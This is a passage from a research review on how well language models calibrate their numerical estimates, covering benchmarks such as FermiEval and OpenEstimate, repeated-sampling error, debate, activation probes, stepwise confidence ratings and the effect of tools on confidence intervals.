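The hypothesis also predicts that repeated queries will give different bounds, because the slice moves. With β = 0.65 and a 90% level, the lower bounds should lie between about the 3rd and the 38th percentile of the full distribution, with 5% of them below its 5th percentile. If someone asks many times, the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds should give the 90% interval of the full distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove this for any β but report no experiment. It would be evidence against the hypothesis if the bounds hardly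 moved between queries, or if the pooled intervals still contained the true values too rarely.

Bahaj and colleagues pooled intervals more crudely, taking three of GPT-4o-mini's 95% intervals for each question and keeping the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. Coverage rose from 67% to 76% on MMLU and from 60% to 71% on the medical questions. The slice hypothesis, with β set to match the single intervals, predicts 82% and 79%. So the bounds vary between intervals, but apparently either they vary less than the hypothesis requires or the model's full distribution is too narrow.

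Epstein and colleagues suggest in an appendix that a model reasoning in writing may become overconfident because it settles on particular inputs, such as a contact time of five milliseconds for the tennis ball, and then states only the uncertainty that remains if those inputs are correct. They measure this as the drop in entropy (the spread of the model's probabilities over answers) when the model conditions on its own reasoning. But good reasoning also reduces entropy, so the drop alone does not show overconfidence. In tests by Bahaj and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage on MMLU from 67% to 80% at the 95% level. If this mechanism is real, some other benefit of reasoning outweighed it there.

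GPT-4o-mini seems to have had more information about its uncertainty than its stated intervals reflected. The probabilities it assigned to the possible exponents gave wider and better intervals, and one method for correcting intervals relies on this.

### OpenEstimate

Some Fermi problems have been online for years, so a model may remember the answer. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by computing statistics that probably nobody had published. It uses three large datasets: NHANES, an American health survey; salary data from the job site Glassdoor; and PitchBook, a database of company financing. A program randomly selects up to three attributes, keeps only the rows that match, and averages a quantity over them. The result might be the average weight of American adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a threshold.

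The program discards a subgroup if it is too small or if its average is within 5% of the average for everyone, so a model that recalls the overall average and gives it regardless of the conditions will be wrong by at least 5% on every remaining question. A model that has learned how weight varies with diabetes can still infer a decent estimate.

Models answer with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs held before seeing any data. They choose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and supply its parameters. For example, a lognormal prior with a median of $30 and a spread of 0.3 puts 95% of its probability between roughly $17 and $54. The prompt stresses that the spread should express uncertainty about the group's average, not the variation between its members. Using that variation as the spread would make the prior far too wide.

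Renda and colleagues compared the models' priors with estimates of the average made from five people, job postings or companies drawn at random from the subgroup. They found that most of the models had average errors no lower than those of the five-sample estimates, and so described a prior as worth about five data points. The table gives the share of questions on which the prior of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, was closer to the truth than an estimate from a sample.

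| Dataset | 5 data points | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries (Glassdoor) | 37% | 22% | 13% | 9% |
| Company finance (PitchBook) | 51% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Health (NHANES) | 74% | 60% | 47% | 38% |

The figure of five summarizes results that differ widely. By this measure, o4-mini's prior was as informative as a sample of between 10 and 20 people on health, but fewer than five postings on salaries. These results depend on the data as much as on the model. If salaries within a group are similar, a handful of postings is enough to estimate the average closely. Company funding is so uneven that a sample of 30 companies may give an estimate of the average little better than a sample of five, which would explain why the values in the second row barely change.

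o4-mini's prior was mediocre but still useful when combined with data. In every case, for at least half of the questions, updating the prior on the sample gave a better estimate than starting from no information. For company finance with 20 or 30 data points, this was true of about 80% of questions.

Calibration also depended on the subject. If a model's prior is a well-calibrated normal distribution, 80% of true values should lie within 1.28 standard deviations of its mean. On company finance, even the best models' intervals had to extend three standard deviations from the mean to contain 80% of the true values. On salaries, the models tended to be underconfident. In all three domains, the true value fell in the lowest quarter of the prior more than 25% of the time, so the models' estimates tended to be too high.

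The priors were also of limited help in identifying which estimates to distrust. Renda and colleagues ranked each model's answers by stated spread and by actual error. The two rankings agreed reasonably well on health, but not reliably on salaries or company finance. This weak agreement is the interval counterpart of a low AUROC. Widening every prior by the same factor would not help, because the ranking by spread would stay the same. Changing the prompt, the temperature or the reasoning effort made no important difference.

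The design has almost everything needed to compare recall with derivation. Of the 178 statistics, 19, such as the average weight of American adults, have no conditions, and a model may well recall published figures for these. Another 53 have one condition, 60 have two and 46 have three. If a model's confidence becomes less trustworthy as it relies more on derivation and less on recall, overconfidence should grow with the number of conditions.

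Renda and colleagues, however, break their results down by domain, not by number of conditions. Their data and code are public, so anyone could do the analysis, but the benchmark is small for it. Only 19 questions have no conditions and 46 have the most, so the difference in coverage between the two groups for a single model would have a margin of error of up to about 27 percentage points. Fourteen of the 19 unconditional statistics also come from the health survey, so the comparison would have to stay mostly within that dataset.

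### Four hundred population statistics

The most recent closed-book test, in which models have no access to tools or documents, also has the least favorable results. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for an estimate and a 95% interval on 400 questions. They drew 100 questions from each of four sources: a set of personality tests, NHANES, Glassdoor and NCD-RisC, which compiles rates of conditions such as diabetes and obesity by country, sex and year. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025.

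Across all models and settings, the 95% intervals covered between 9% and 44% of the true values. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals covered 42.6%, and its median error was about 23%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model tested, coverage was 9.5% and the median error was about 90%. Two models without a reasoning mode were about as overconfident as the rest.

Nine of the models could reason at low, medium or high effort. More effort made their intervals wider relative to the estimates but did not significantly change coverage, perhaps because longer reasoning can't supply a missing fact. GPT-5.2 was an exception in accuracy, as its median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium. In other cases, more effort seemed to reduce accuracy only because the models had answered a different set of questions. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model failed to answer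 89% of the time because it ran out of tokens, and its median error on the remaining questions was 6%. At high effort, it answered every question and its median error was 24%. Gemini 3 Pro showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

On the health survey's percentage questions, the models clearly tended to guess too low, with a median answer of 18.0% against a true median of 40.3%. They seem to have defaulted to low rates for health conditions when they lacked better information. Yet on averages from the same survey, Renda and colleagues found that models guessed too high. The two studies used different models and quantities, but the contrast suggests that a bias correction learned on one kind of statistic may worsen estimates of another.

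Some of the low coverage may be due to ambiguous questions. One asks for the percentage of people from Germany who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" but, as printed, doesn't define the cutoff. A model that assumes the top 2% and one that assumes the top 10% will give intervals that barely overlap. Many models asked for clarification, which Hobor and colleagues call appropriate, but they had to drop those replies as invalid, so the coverage figures include only cases in which a model answered without clarification. About a quarter of Claude Haiku's replies were invalid.

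A median error of 90% also looks too large to come from ignorance alone, since most of the quantities are percentages and averages. Misread units could produce errors of that size, and Renda and colleagues had to exclude one small Llama model from most of their analysis because it misread units.

### Why the coverage figures cannot be ranked

The 65% in FermiEval and the 9–44% in the later test refer to different nominal levels, which is one reason they don't show that newer models have become more overconfident. One way to allow for this difference is to calculate how much wider the intervals would have to be to reach their nominal level if the errors followed a bell curve.

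| Study | Model | Nominal level | Coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 63% | 1.8 times |
| Epstein and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 64% | 2.8 times |
| Hobor and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 42.6% | 3.5 times |
| Hobor and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 9.5% | 16 times |

The first two rows concern the same model and the same questions, so even this measure depends on the level the experimenter chooses. It also doesn't reflect differences in scale. Doubling an interval in FermiEval means doubling the number of powers of ten it spans, while doubling one in the study by Hobor and colleagues usually means adding a few percentage points.

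The scale also affects how hard it is for an interval to contain the true value. In FermiEval, the narrowest interval is a single power of ten, which counts as correct if the true value is within a factor of about 3.2 of it in either direction. The same tolerance around an estimate of 20% in a health survey would run from 6% to 63% and would contain most of the answers. If a model's interval is 20% ± 2 and the survey found 25%, the interval misses the true value, even though the error would be small for a Fermi problem.

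The answer key may itself be inaccurate. Suppose 40% of a population has some trait, and the key comes from a survey of 500 people, which has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If a model knew the population figure perfectly and answered 40% ± 1, its interval would contain the survey result only about 35% of the time. Hobor and colleagues required minimum group sizes such as 500, so sampling error could matter for narrow intervals, though it can't account for median errors of 23% or more. In FermiEval, some answers in the key are wrong or arguable, such as the one about pennies covering Pennsylvania. A model can't allow for either problem unless it knows how the experimenter made the key.

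Coverage can vary just as much between datasets when the model and the task stay the same. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) asks models for regression coefficients, which describe how much each factor contributes to an outcome. A Claude model's 95% intervals contained all ten coefficients for a diabetes dataset but only four of ten for a breast cancer dataset. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the counts were nine and one. An average over such datasets depends mainly on which ones the experimenter included.

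Part of the severe overconfidence in interval tests may come from the difficulty of turning a probability into a pair of bounds. In these tests the experimenter fixes the probability and the model chooses the width. In LifeEval, the test on ages at death, the experimenter fixed the width and the model gave the probability, and the reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested were close to calibrated. The comparison is only suggestive, because life tables are well documented, unlike a subgroup's average blood pressure. A direct check would be to show a model its own 95% interval in a new conversation and ask how likely the interval is to contain the true value. If the model answered 50%, its knowledge of its own uncertainty would be better than its intervals imply.

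### Intervals for recalled numbers

None of the three closed-book tests includes a matched set of recalled quantities. The medical questions of Bahaj and colleagues come closest, since many ask for a fact that a textbook states outright. GPT-4o-mini's 95% intervals covered 60% of the answers to those questions and 59% of the answers in FermiEval.

Despite the similar results, the model may not be equally overconfident about recalled and estimated numbers, because the two tests were scored differently. A medical answer such as three doses has to lie between the model's exact bounds, while a Fermi answer has to match only to the nearest power of ten. Under the stricter standard, coverage on the Fermi questions would probably have been lower. The prompts also differed. Step-by-step reasoning raised coverage on the medical questions to 68%, and FermiEval allowed brief reasoning, so it isn't clear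 which of the two medical figures should be compared with the FermiEval result.

The other two question sets in that study are less useful for testing recall. MMLU includes mathematics and physics problems as well as factual questions. FinQA questions concern figures in a particular company's report, but the prompt template that Bahaj and colleagues describe has no place for the report. GPT-4o-mini's 95% intervals covered 21% of the FinQA answers. A sensible reply would have been a very wide range or a refusal, so the result shows that the model was overconfident about numbers it had little chance of recalling or deriving.

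### Newer models

The newest models in the closed-book tests date from late 2025, and FermiEval used small models that were already outdated when it appeared. Model size made a large difference in the study by Hobor and colleagues, so the results for GPT-4o-mini are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

The available evidence on newer models comes from tasks that give them data or let them search for information. *CausalDS* (2026) asks agents to analyse a dataset, estimate how much one factor affects another, and give a 95% interval for the effect. GPT-6 Astra's intervals covered 46% of the true effects, although most were only somewhat too narrow. Every model in the study did worse on interval coverage than on any other aspect of the task. Each run had few questions, 7 in one exam and 34 in the other. Qin and Andriushchenko found a smaller shortfall in forecasting tests where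 models could search for information, with coverage of about 75% for 90% intervals.

An agent with a dataset can calculate a standard error from a textbook formula, but a model working from memory can't. If GPT-6 Astra's intervals were too narrow even when it had a dataset, better models' intervals are probably still too narrow for quantities they must estimate from memory. But the causal task adds another source of error, because an agent that adjusts for the wrong variables will get a precise estimate of the wrong effect. Rerunning OpenEstimate on current models, with results for each number of conditions, would test this more directly.

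## Whether repeated answers or step-by-step confidence reveal a wrong derivation

A user who distrusts a model's stated range can ask the same question several times to see whether the answers agree, or ask for a confidence rating after each step, which might show where the work went wrong. Researchers with access to the model's internal activations can also search them for signs of uncertainty. Repeated questioning exposed DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays, because it gave a different date each time. Repetition is much less useful for Fermi problems, where a model may give almost the same answer every time and be wrong by a factor of 100.

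### The error that repeated answers share

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Carolina Fortuna and Blaž Bertalanič analysed 2.51 million answers from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The questions were 529 Fermi problems from the collection by Kalyan and colleagues, and most of the models answered each one about 350 times. The order-of-magnitude error of answer *k* to question *j* is the sum of three parts:

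$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, *c* is the additional error it repeats in every answer to question *j*, and *u* is the part that varies between answers. Together, μ and *c* make up the *item-level error*. Suppose the true value is 1 billion and five attempts give 6, 8, 10, 10 and 20 million. The highest answer is about three times the lowest, but their geometric mean is too low by a factor of about 100.

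For the median model, *c* accounted for a share ρ = 0.906 of the variance in error across questions. Averaging reduces only *u*, so *N* answers are worth fewer answers with independent errors:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,\rho}$$

For 30 answers this is 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.10. Even an unlimited number of answers would give only 1/0.906, also about 1.10. In the experiment, combining 30 answers reduced the average error by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. If the answers to each question had scattered around the true value, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

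After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted each question's average error for a given run, the correlation between answers to the same question was close to zero for every model. The attempts were already independent, so influence between answers is not the cause, and isolating the attempts further would not help.

### Ranges drawn from repeated answers

Repeated answers can be turned into a 90% range by taking 1.64 standard deviations on each side of their mean. If errors follow a bell curve and the model has no overall bias, a range based on many answers contains the true value with probability

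$$\text{coverage} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(1.64\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}\right) - 1$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. With ρ = 0.906, coverage is about 40%. The range would have to be about three times as wide to reach 90%.

The same formula gives a much better result when each answer comes from a different model, because the correlation between errors is then only 0.591.

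| Source of the answers | Shared part of the error variance | What 30 answers are worth | Coverage of a 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, asked repeatedly | 0.906 | 1.10 answers | 40% |
| Different models | 0.591 | 1.65 answers | 83% |

Asking thirty different models would barely improve the estimate, but the spread of their answers would give a much better calibrated range. Both coverage figures are rough because extreme errors are more common than in a bell curve and the scatter varies between questions.

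On many questions, a model's repeated answers hardly vary. For five of the 15 models, at least three out of five answers were identical or nearly identical on half of the questions. Llama 3.3 70B was one of these models, yet only 24% of its answers were within a factor of about 3 of the truth.

The scatter also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 for four models, the range spanned by the middle half of ten answers grew from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 2.7, while the error of the combined answer changed by about 1% at most. For Qwen3-8B, one of the four, the formula gives a coverage of 25% at the lower temperature and 36% at the higher one. Raising the temperature adds no information to the model, so part of its apparent uncertainty comes from a setting the user chose.

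The shared part also varied between models, from 0.704 for gpt-oss-20b to 0.968 for Llama 3.3 70B on the Science Olympiad questions that Epstein and colleagues used for FermiEval. These values would give coverages of 71% and 24%. Gpt-oss-20b was also the most accurate model, but accuracy alone can't explain the differences, since Llama was more accurate than most of the others.

Even if the scatter among a model's repeated answers is too small on average, it could still be larger on the questions the model gets most wrong. It would then help a user decide which estimates to check, just as poorly calibrated confidence can have a good AUROC. The value of ρ does not show whether this happens, which would require comparing the scatter on each question with the size of the error.

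The experiment is also a weak test of written derivations. The researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning but told the models to write the final number first, and they switched off the models' thinking modes, so any derivation before the number had to happen inside the network. In a variant with a mixed group of five models, each model listed its factors first and software multiplied them. The variance among answers to the same question rose from 4.0 to 10.6 (in squared orders of magnitude), and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%.

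### The pull toward a million

All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. The typical error was zero for a true value of about 2 million (10^6.3), and for the median model it fell by 0.37 orders of magnitude with each tenfold increase in the true value. At that rate, the typical guess is about 8 billion for a quantity of 1 trillion and about 4,000 for a quantity of 100.

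Some of this compression is unavoidable. Anyone who estimates from incomplete information does best to stay near ordinary values, and so will underestimate quantities that turn out to be enormous. Raising every large estimate to compensate would be a mistake. When Fortuna and Bertalanič predicted the true value from the estimate, the slope was below one, so the largest estimates were on average too large. If one of these models answers "1 trillion", a reader can expect the true value to be lower, even though the models underestimate quantities that really are about 1 trillion.

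Compression explained only 17% of the variance in *c* for the median model. Most of the shared error is specific to the question, as it would be if a model always recalled the same wrong value for an input or always left out the same factor.

### Debate and mixed teams

Letting copies of a model discuss their answers made them agree without making them much more accurate. In teams of five, each copy saw the others' answers and revised its own twice. The middle half of a team's answers spanned a factor of 1.6 before the discussion and 1.03 after it. The standard deviation of *c* stayed at 2.64 orders of magnitude. The error after discussion was 2.1% lower than that of a single answer, but discussion took 15 times as much generation. In 22.5% of these teams, a parsing fault showed a copy a garbled version of another's number, but excluding those teams did not change the result.

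In a second set of runs, copies that revised their answers without seeing the others' gained at least as much, and their answers spread out instead of converging. So the small gain seems to come from revising, while the agreement comes from seeing the other answers. Someone who saw only the last round of a debate could easily mistake the near-unanimity for evidence that the answer is correct.

Mixing models helped more. Combining five models of similar accuracy gave an error 6.6% lower than the average for teams made of copies of each model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič scored was significantly better than a team of copies of gpt-oss-20b, so a user would do at least as well by picking the most accurate model.

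Mixing has limited benefits because different models tend to make the same mistakes. The correlation between two models' average errors on each question was 0.60–0.69 after allowing for compression and extreme values, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families. Similar training text, misleading questions or errors in the answer key could explain the shared mistakes. On 29 of the 529 questions, the models agreed with one another and differed from the key by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude. Four of these could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Removing all 29 questions reduced the models' average shared error by only 5.3%, so errors in the key are not the main cause.

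### Reading a model's distribution from its activations

Probing a model's activations may give the same distribution of answers with less compute than sampling it hundreds of times. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers to continue and trained probes on its activations from before it wrote the next number. The probes identified the order of magnitude of the model's typical answer more than 90% of the time. Other probes recovered the quantiles of its answers, such as the value that 95% of its samples fall below.

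The loss for a quantile probe shows what these results mean. For a quantile level τ, a predicted value *q* and an outcome *y*, it is

$$L = \max\bigl(\tau\,(y-q),\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y)\bigr)$$

At the 95% level, the best *q* has 5% of outcomes above it, for the same reason that the interval score rewards an honest upper bound. In this experiment, the outcome *y* was a sample from Llama. The probe's intervals are well calibrated because they contain the right share of the model's own answers, but this doesn't measure how many true values they contain.

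If a model's samples cluster around 10 million and the truth is 1 billion, a probe that predicts the samples perfectly will give a narrow range around 10 million. On the Fermi problems above, its 90% ranges would contain the true value roughly 40% of the time, as ranges from repeated sampling do. Training the probe on true values would test whether the activations contain any information about the error the samples share. Piskorz and colleagues do show that some of a model's uncertainty about a number exists before it writes the first digit. But their model had the whole series in its prompt, so it did not have to recall uncertain inputs.

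### Confidence while the model works

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested whether models detect a wrong step right after making it. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters made 15,200 attempts at problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. After each step, they rated their confidence in that step and their confidence that all the work so far was right (the "on-track" rating).

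Theron kept the problems that a model solved in some attempts but not in others, so its mistakes were not simply due to problems beyond its ability. Claude Opus 5.5 then looked for the first wrong step in each attempt, using the reference solution but without seeing the ratings. It identified a first error in 2,017 attempts. On 100 flawed solutions that people had already labelled, it found the exact step 85 times.

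| Model | On-track rating at the first error | Errors where the rating fell by 10 points or more | AUROC of the on-track rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 1.6% | 0.537 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 8.7% | 0.561 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.500 |

The AUROC only compares work that has gone wrong with work that is still right at the same position in a solution. An attempt usually stays wrong after its first error, so later steps are more often wrong. Without the restriction to the same position, the step number alone has an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74.

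The ratings are also inconsistent with each other. If each step rating is the chance that the step is right given that the earlier ones are, the on-track rating should be the product of the step ratings. At the first error, the product of Qwen's step ratings was about 86%, but its on-track rating was 95%. The models mostly repeated the step rating as the on-track rating and barely adjusted it for the number of steps. Reporting the product would still not show which step was wrong, because the step ratings hardly changed at the error.

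The models did respond to low confidence ratings that were inserted into their solutions. Theron cut off solutions just after the wrong step, replaced both ratings with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. With the low rating, the share of correct final answers rose from 21.2% to 27.5% for Qwen, from 10.6% to 20.8% for Llama, from 4.7% to 8.4% for Mistral and from 2.0% to 24.5% for Phi-4. Adding a prompt instruction to re-examine the work whenever the rating was below 50% raised Phi-4's share to 38.5%.

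Doubt about a correct step does harm, however. When Theron put the low rating after sound work, Llama's share of correct answers fell from 81.8% to 68.8%. An outside checker that inserts a low rating whenever it suspects an error therefore helps only if enough of its suspicions are right:

$$\text{break-even precision} = \frac{\text{loss on sound steps}}{\text{gain on wrong steps} + \text{loss on sound steps}}$$

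For Llama this is 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. It is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral.

These problems supply their inputs, so the results apply to calculated numbers. An estimated number often has no single wrong step to notice. A guess that a shower lasts 8 minutes may be reasonable and still far from the truth.

### Scoring the steps from outside

Other researchers have tried to score steps without relying on the model's ratings, for example by using agreement between solutions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, sampled 20 solutions per question and turned each into a graph of intermediate results. A step gets a high score if it matches the steps that correct solutions have in common.

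Their best method had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.81 for identifying wrong steps, depending on the model and dataset. P(True), applied to single steps, scored only 0.40 to 0.53. The best method's ECE was still high, at 0.18 to 0.41, so its scores are more useful for ranking steps than as probabilities.

To build the shared pattern, the researchers need to know which final answers are correct. When they used the majority answer instead on questions that require linking several facts, AUROC barely changed for Phi-4-reasoning (0.662 to 0.661) but fell from 0.647 to 0.573 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose majority answers were much less reliable. Relying on the majority answer could be a severe weakness on Fermi problems. If every attempt uses the same wrong contact time for a tennis ball, the shared pattern will include that input, which will then get a high score.

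Another approach is to check whether each step follows logically, but a judge that reads a whole solution may accept a late step because it follows from an earlier mistake. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by running the check many times, using only the claims already accepted in each run as premises. If the judge gives a claim an 80% chance of following from the premises, the claim is kept as a premise in about 80% of the runs. A later claim that certainly follows from it, and has no other support, then also scores about 80%, because it depends on the uncertain claim.

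For a solution with ten steps, 265 runs are enough to estimate every score to within 0.1 with 90% probability. This guarantee covers only sampling error, so more runs won't correct the score of a step that the judge consistently misjudges.

On long artificial chains, the method of You and colleagues had an F1 score (which combines missed errors and false alarms) of 90.3%, 27.6 points above the next best method. On PRMBench, a benchmark of flawed reasoning, a judge that read the whole solution did about as well or better. It scored 0.643 against the method's 0.640 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and 0.675 against 0.636 with Qwen3-4B. The method also requires someone to supply the probability that each starting claim is true. That is easy when the question states the inputs, but for an estimated number, those probabilities are most of what the user wants to know.

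Confidence can also be carried from step to step using token probabilities. Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, compute a value *q* for each step from the probabilities of its relevant tokens and update a running total:

$$p_i = \delta\,q_i + (1-\delta)\,p_{i-1}$$

The weight δ determines how quickly earlier steps lose influence. On mathematics from the Chinese college entrance examination, this weighted average gave Qwen3-8B an ECE of 3.6%, compared with 12.2% for agreement between samples. But a weighted average does not compound the risk of error across steps. For ten steps at 95% confidence each, it gives 95%, while the product is about 60%. Its good calibration on one examination may therefore not carry over to much longer derivations. Mao and Venkat did not report AUROC, so it is unclear how well their scores identify individual wrong answers.

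*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does report both ECE and AUROC. Its method takes a confidence score from the model's activations and adjusts it using evidence about whether the steps support the conclusion. Across question-answering datasets, ECE was up to 45% lower than with competing methods, but AUROC was only 3.1% higher on average, so much of the benefit came from bringing overall confidence closer to accuracy. The questions did not ask for numerical estimates, where the steps can fully support the conclusion even when an input is wrong.

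### Familiarity and arithmetic inside the model

Recall may have an internal warning signal that derivation lacks. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, produces some of its answers. It does this using *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

Anthropic's summary of the research describes a circuit that is on by default and makes the model reply that it has too little information. A well-known name, such as basketball player Michael Jordan's, activates "known entity" features that suppress this circuit. The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model gives no sport when asked which one he plays. When the researchers activated the features artificially, the model replied that Batkin plays chess. The same failure can happen naturally if a name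 is familiar to the model but the model has no other information about the person.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals for athletes and films in a base model. They showed that these signals also influenced whether the chat version refused to answer. Pretraining seems to produce the signals, and later tuning uses them.

This signal reflects how familiar the subject of a question is, so it may be a poor guide to whether the model knows a particular number. A model can be very familiar with Norway and have no stored figure for how many dentists work there. Fermi problems nearly always concern familiar things, such as showers, tennis balls and jelly beans. If the same features control refusals on these problems, they would suppress the model's default caution whether or not it knew the inputs. This is a prediction, because the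 experiments used names rather than quantities.

Parts of the mechanism that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 are also active in texts with no visible sum. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where it helped predict that a measurement starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the same feature helped produce the year 1995, because the model was adding the volume number to a year just before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, so the model was calculating at least part of a publication year that it might seem to have recalled.

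When a model miscalculates, its activations contain signs of the error. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes simple probes that read both the answer a model is about to give and the correct one, even when they differ. A related probe predicted whether the model's answer would be right with over 90% accuracy, on a dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Probes trained on plain sums also classified intermediate results in longer solutions as right or wrong with over 80% accuracy.

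Some of that success could come from recognising hard sums. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* checks for this. Early in the reasoning, activations added little to a prediction based on the question's difficulty, but they could still distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

So models do have some internal signal of error when they derive a number, but they may not use it as they use the signals for recalled facts. For recall, artificially activating the familiarity features changes whether a model answers, and Kumaran and colleagues showed that a stored confidence signal affects Gemma's ratings for trivia. The arithmetic experiments show that a probe can detect signs of error, but not that those signs affect the model's stated confidence. The nearly constant ratings in Theron's experiment suggest that small models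 make little use of any such signal, though nobody has yet tested both findings on the same model and problems.

Estimated numbers are even harder to check. A probe can find the correct sum of 36 and 59 because the prompt determines it, but the activations can't contain the true number of piano tuners in a city if the model has never learned the inputs to that estimate. At best, they might show how well the model has learned each input.

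### What remains untested in frontier reasoning models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small or older models. Fortuna and Bertalanič limited replies to 1,024 tokens, and they list longer reasoning and looking up reference values for each factor as untested ways to reduce the shared error. Longer reasoning might reveal an error if the model derives an estimate in several ways and the results disagree, but it might also make the model more confident in a wrong answer if every derivation uses the same mistaken input.

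Theron tested ordinary instruction-tuned models, whereas developers train reasoning models to go back and revise their work. Results from Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that this training may not be enough for a model to recognise its own wrong steps. Two of their three models were reasoning models, with about 15 and 32 billion parameters, and for both, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.53, barely above chance. The result may not extend to frontier models, which are much larger, or to whether a model corrects a step unprompted, since the test asked about finished steps.

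When Lindsey and colleagues examined a model's internal computation, they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and these were short. They have not shown that the same mechanisms operate across thousands of words of reasoning.

Measuring the shared error in a current model would be comparatively simple. Thirty full attempts at each of the 529 Fermi problems would take 15,870 replies. Recording the inputs and formula in each attempt would also show whether the model repeatedly recalls the same input incorrectly, repeatedly uses the same wrong formula, or makes different mistakes that happen not to show in its final answers.

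## How calculators, code and web search change confidence

A language model can avoid arithmetic slips by using a calculator or running a program it writes, and it can search the web for an input it would otherwise guess. Its confidence in the answer should change to match, but experiments suggest that it often changes by the wrong amount.

### The errors each tool removes

In the shower example, four guesses, each good to within a factor of 2, give a total good to within a factor of 4. A calculator doesn't narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the guesses. But if the model's own arithmetic is right only 82% of the time, using a calculator raises the chance that the range contains the true value from about 74% to 90%.

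Search can narrow the range. If the model finds the town's exact population and the exact flow of its showers, it still has to guess two inputs, how often people shower and for how long. The half-width on the logarithmic scale is then √(2 × 0.301²) = 0.426, a factor of about 2.7. Few towns record showering habits, so further searching may not help much.

Neither tool corrects a wrong formula, and search can make the error worse for calibration because the model narrows its range. If the model finds the flow in gallons but enters it as litres, the total is too low by a factor of 3.8. The original range of a factor of 4 would still contain the true value 53% of the time, but the narrower range of a factor of 2.7 would contain it only about 28% of the time. Search might expose the mistake if it turns up a published total for comparison.

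Planning errors make up a larger share of mistakes as tasks get harder. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) sorts a model's mistakes on Countdown puzzles, where the goal is to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. Without tools, the model often miscalculated whether it was given three numbers or four, but planning errors, which a calculator can't fix, were much more common with four.

A calculator can also lead a model to get a problem wrong that it would otherwise have got right. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), every model corrected some of its wrong answers on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems, when it had a calculator. But Llama 3.2 corrected only 10 answers and got 219 problems wrong that it had solved without the calculator. Models also often failed to use the calculator when they needed it, or used it when they didn't. GPT-5.5 did not use it on many problems where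 it would have changed a wrong answer to a right one, while Gemma 3 used it on almost all the problems where it made no difference.

### Carrying ranges through a simulation

The rule for combining errors is simplest when the inputs multiply and their errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. Code can handle other cases by Monte Carlo simulation. The program draws a random value for each input from a distribution that matches its range, puts the values through the formula and records the result. After 10,000 repetitions, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results are the ends of the 90% range.

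For the shower example, this gives a factor of about 4, the same as the rule. The program would work just as well if the formula also added the water for baths, or if one of the ranges were lopsided. If two inputs share a source of error, the program draws the shared part once per repetition and applies it to both. Random sampling adds very little error. With 10,000 repetitions, the reported 5th percentile will usually lie between the true 4.6th and 5.4th percentiles.

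In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether a model can do this kind of calculation. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six laboratory experiments, and gave the model every probability distribution linking the two. After each result, the model had to state the probability of each class. The hard version has no exact formula, so the solver has to simulate.

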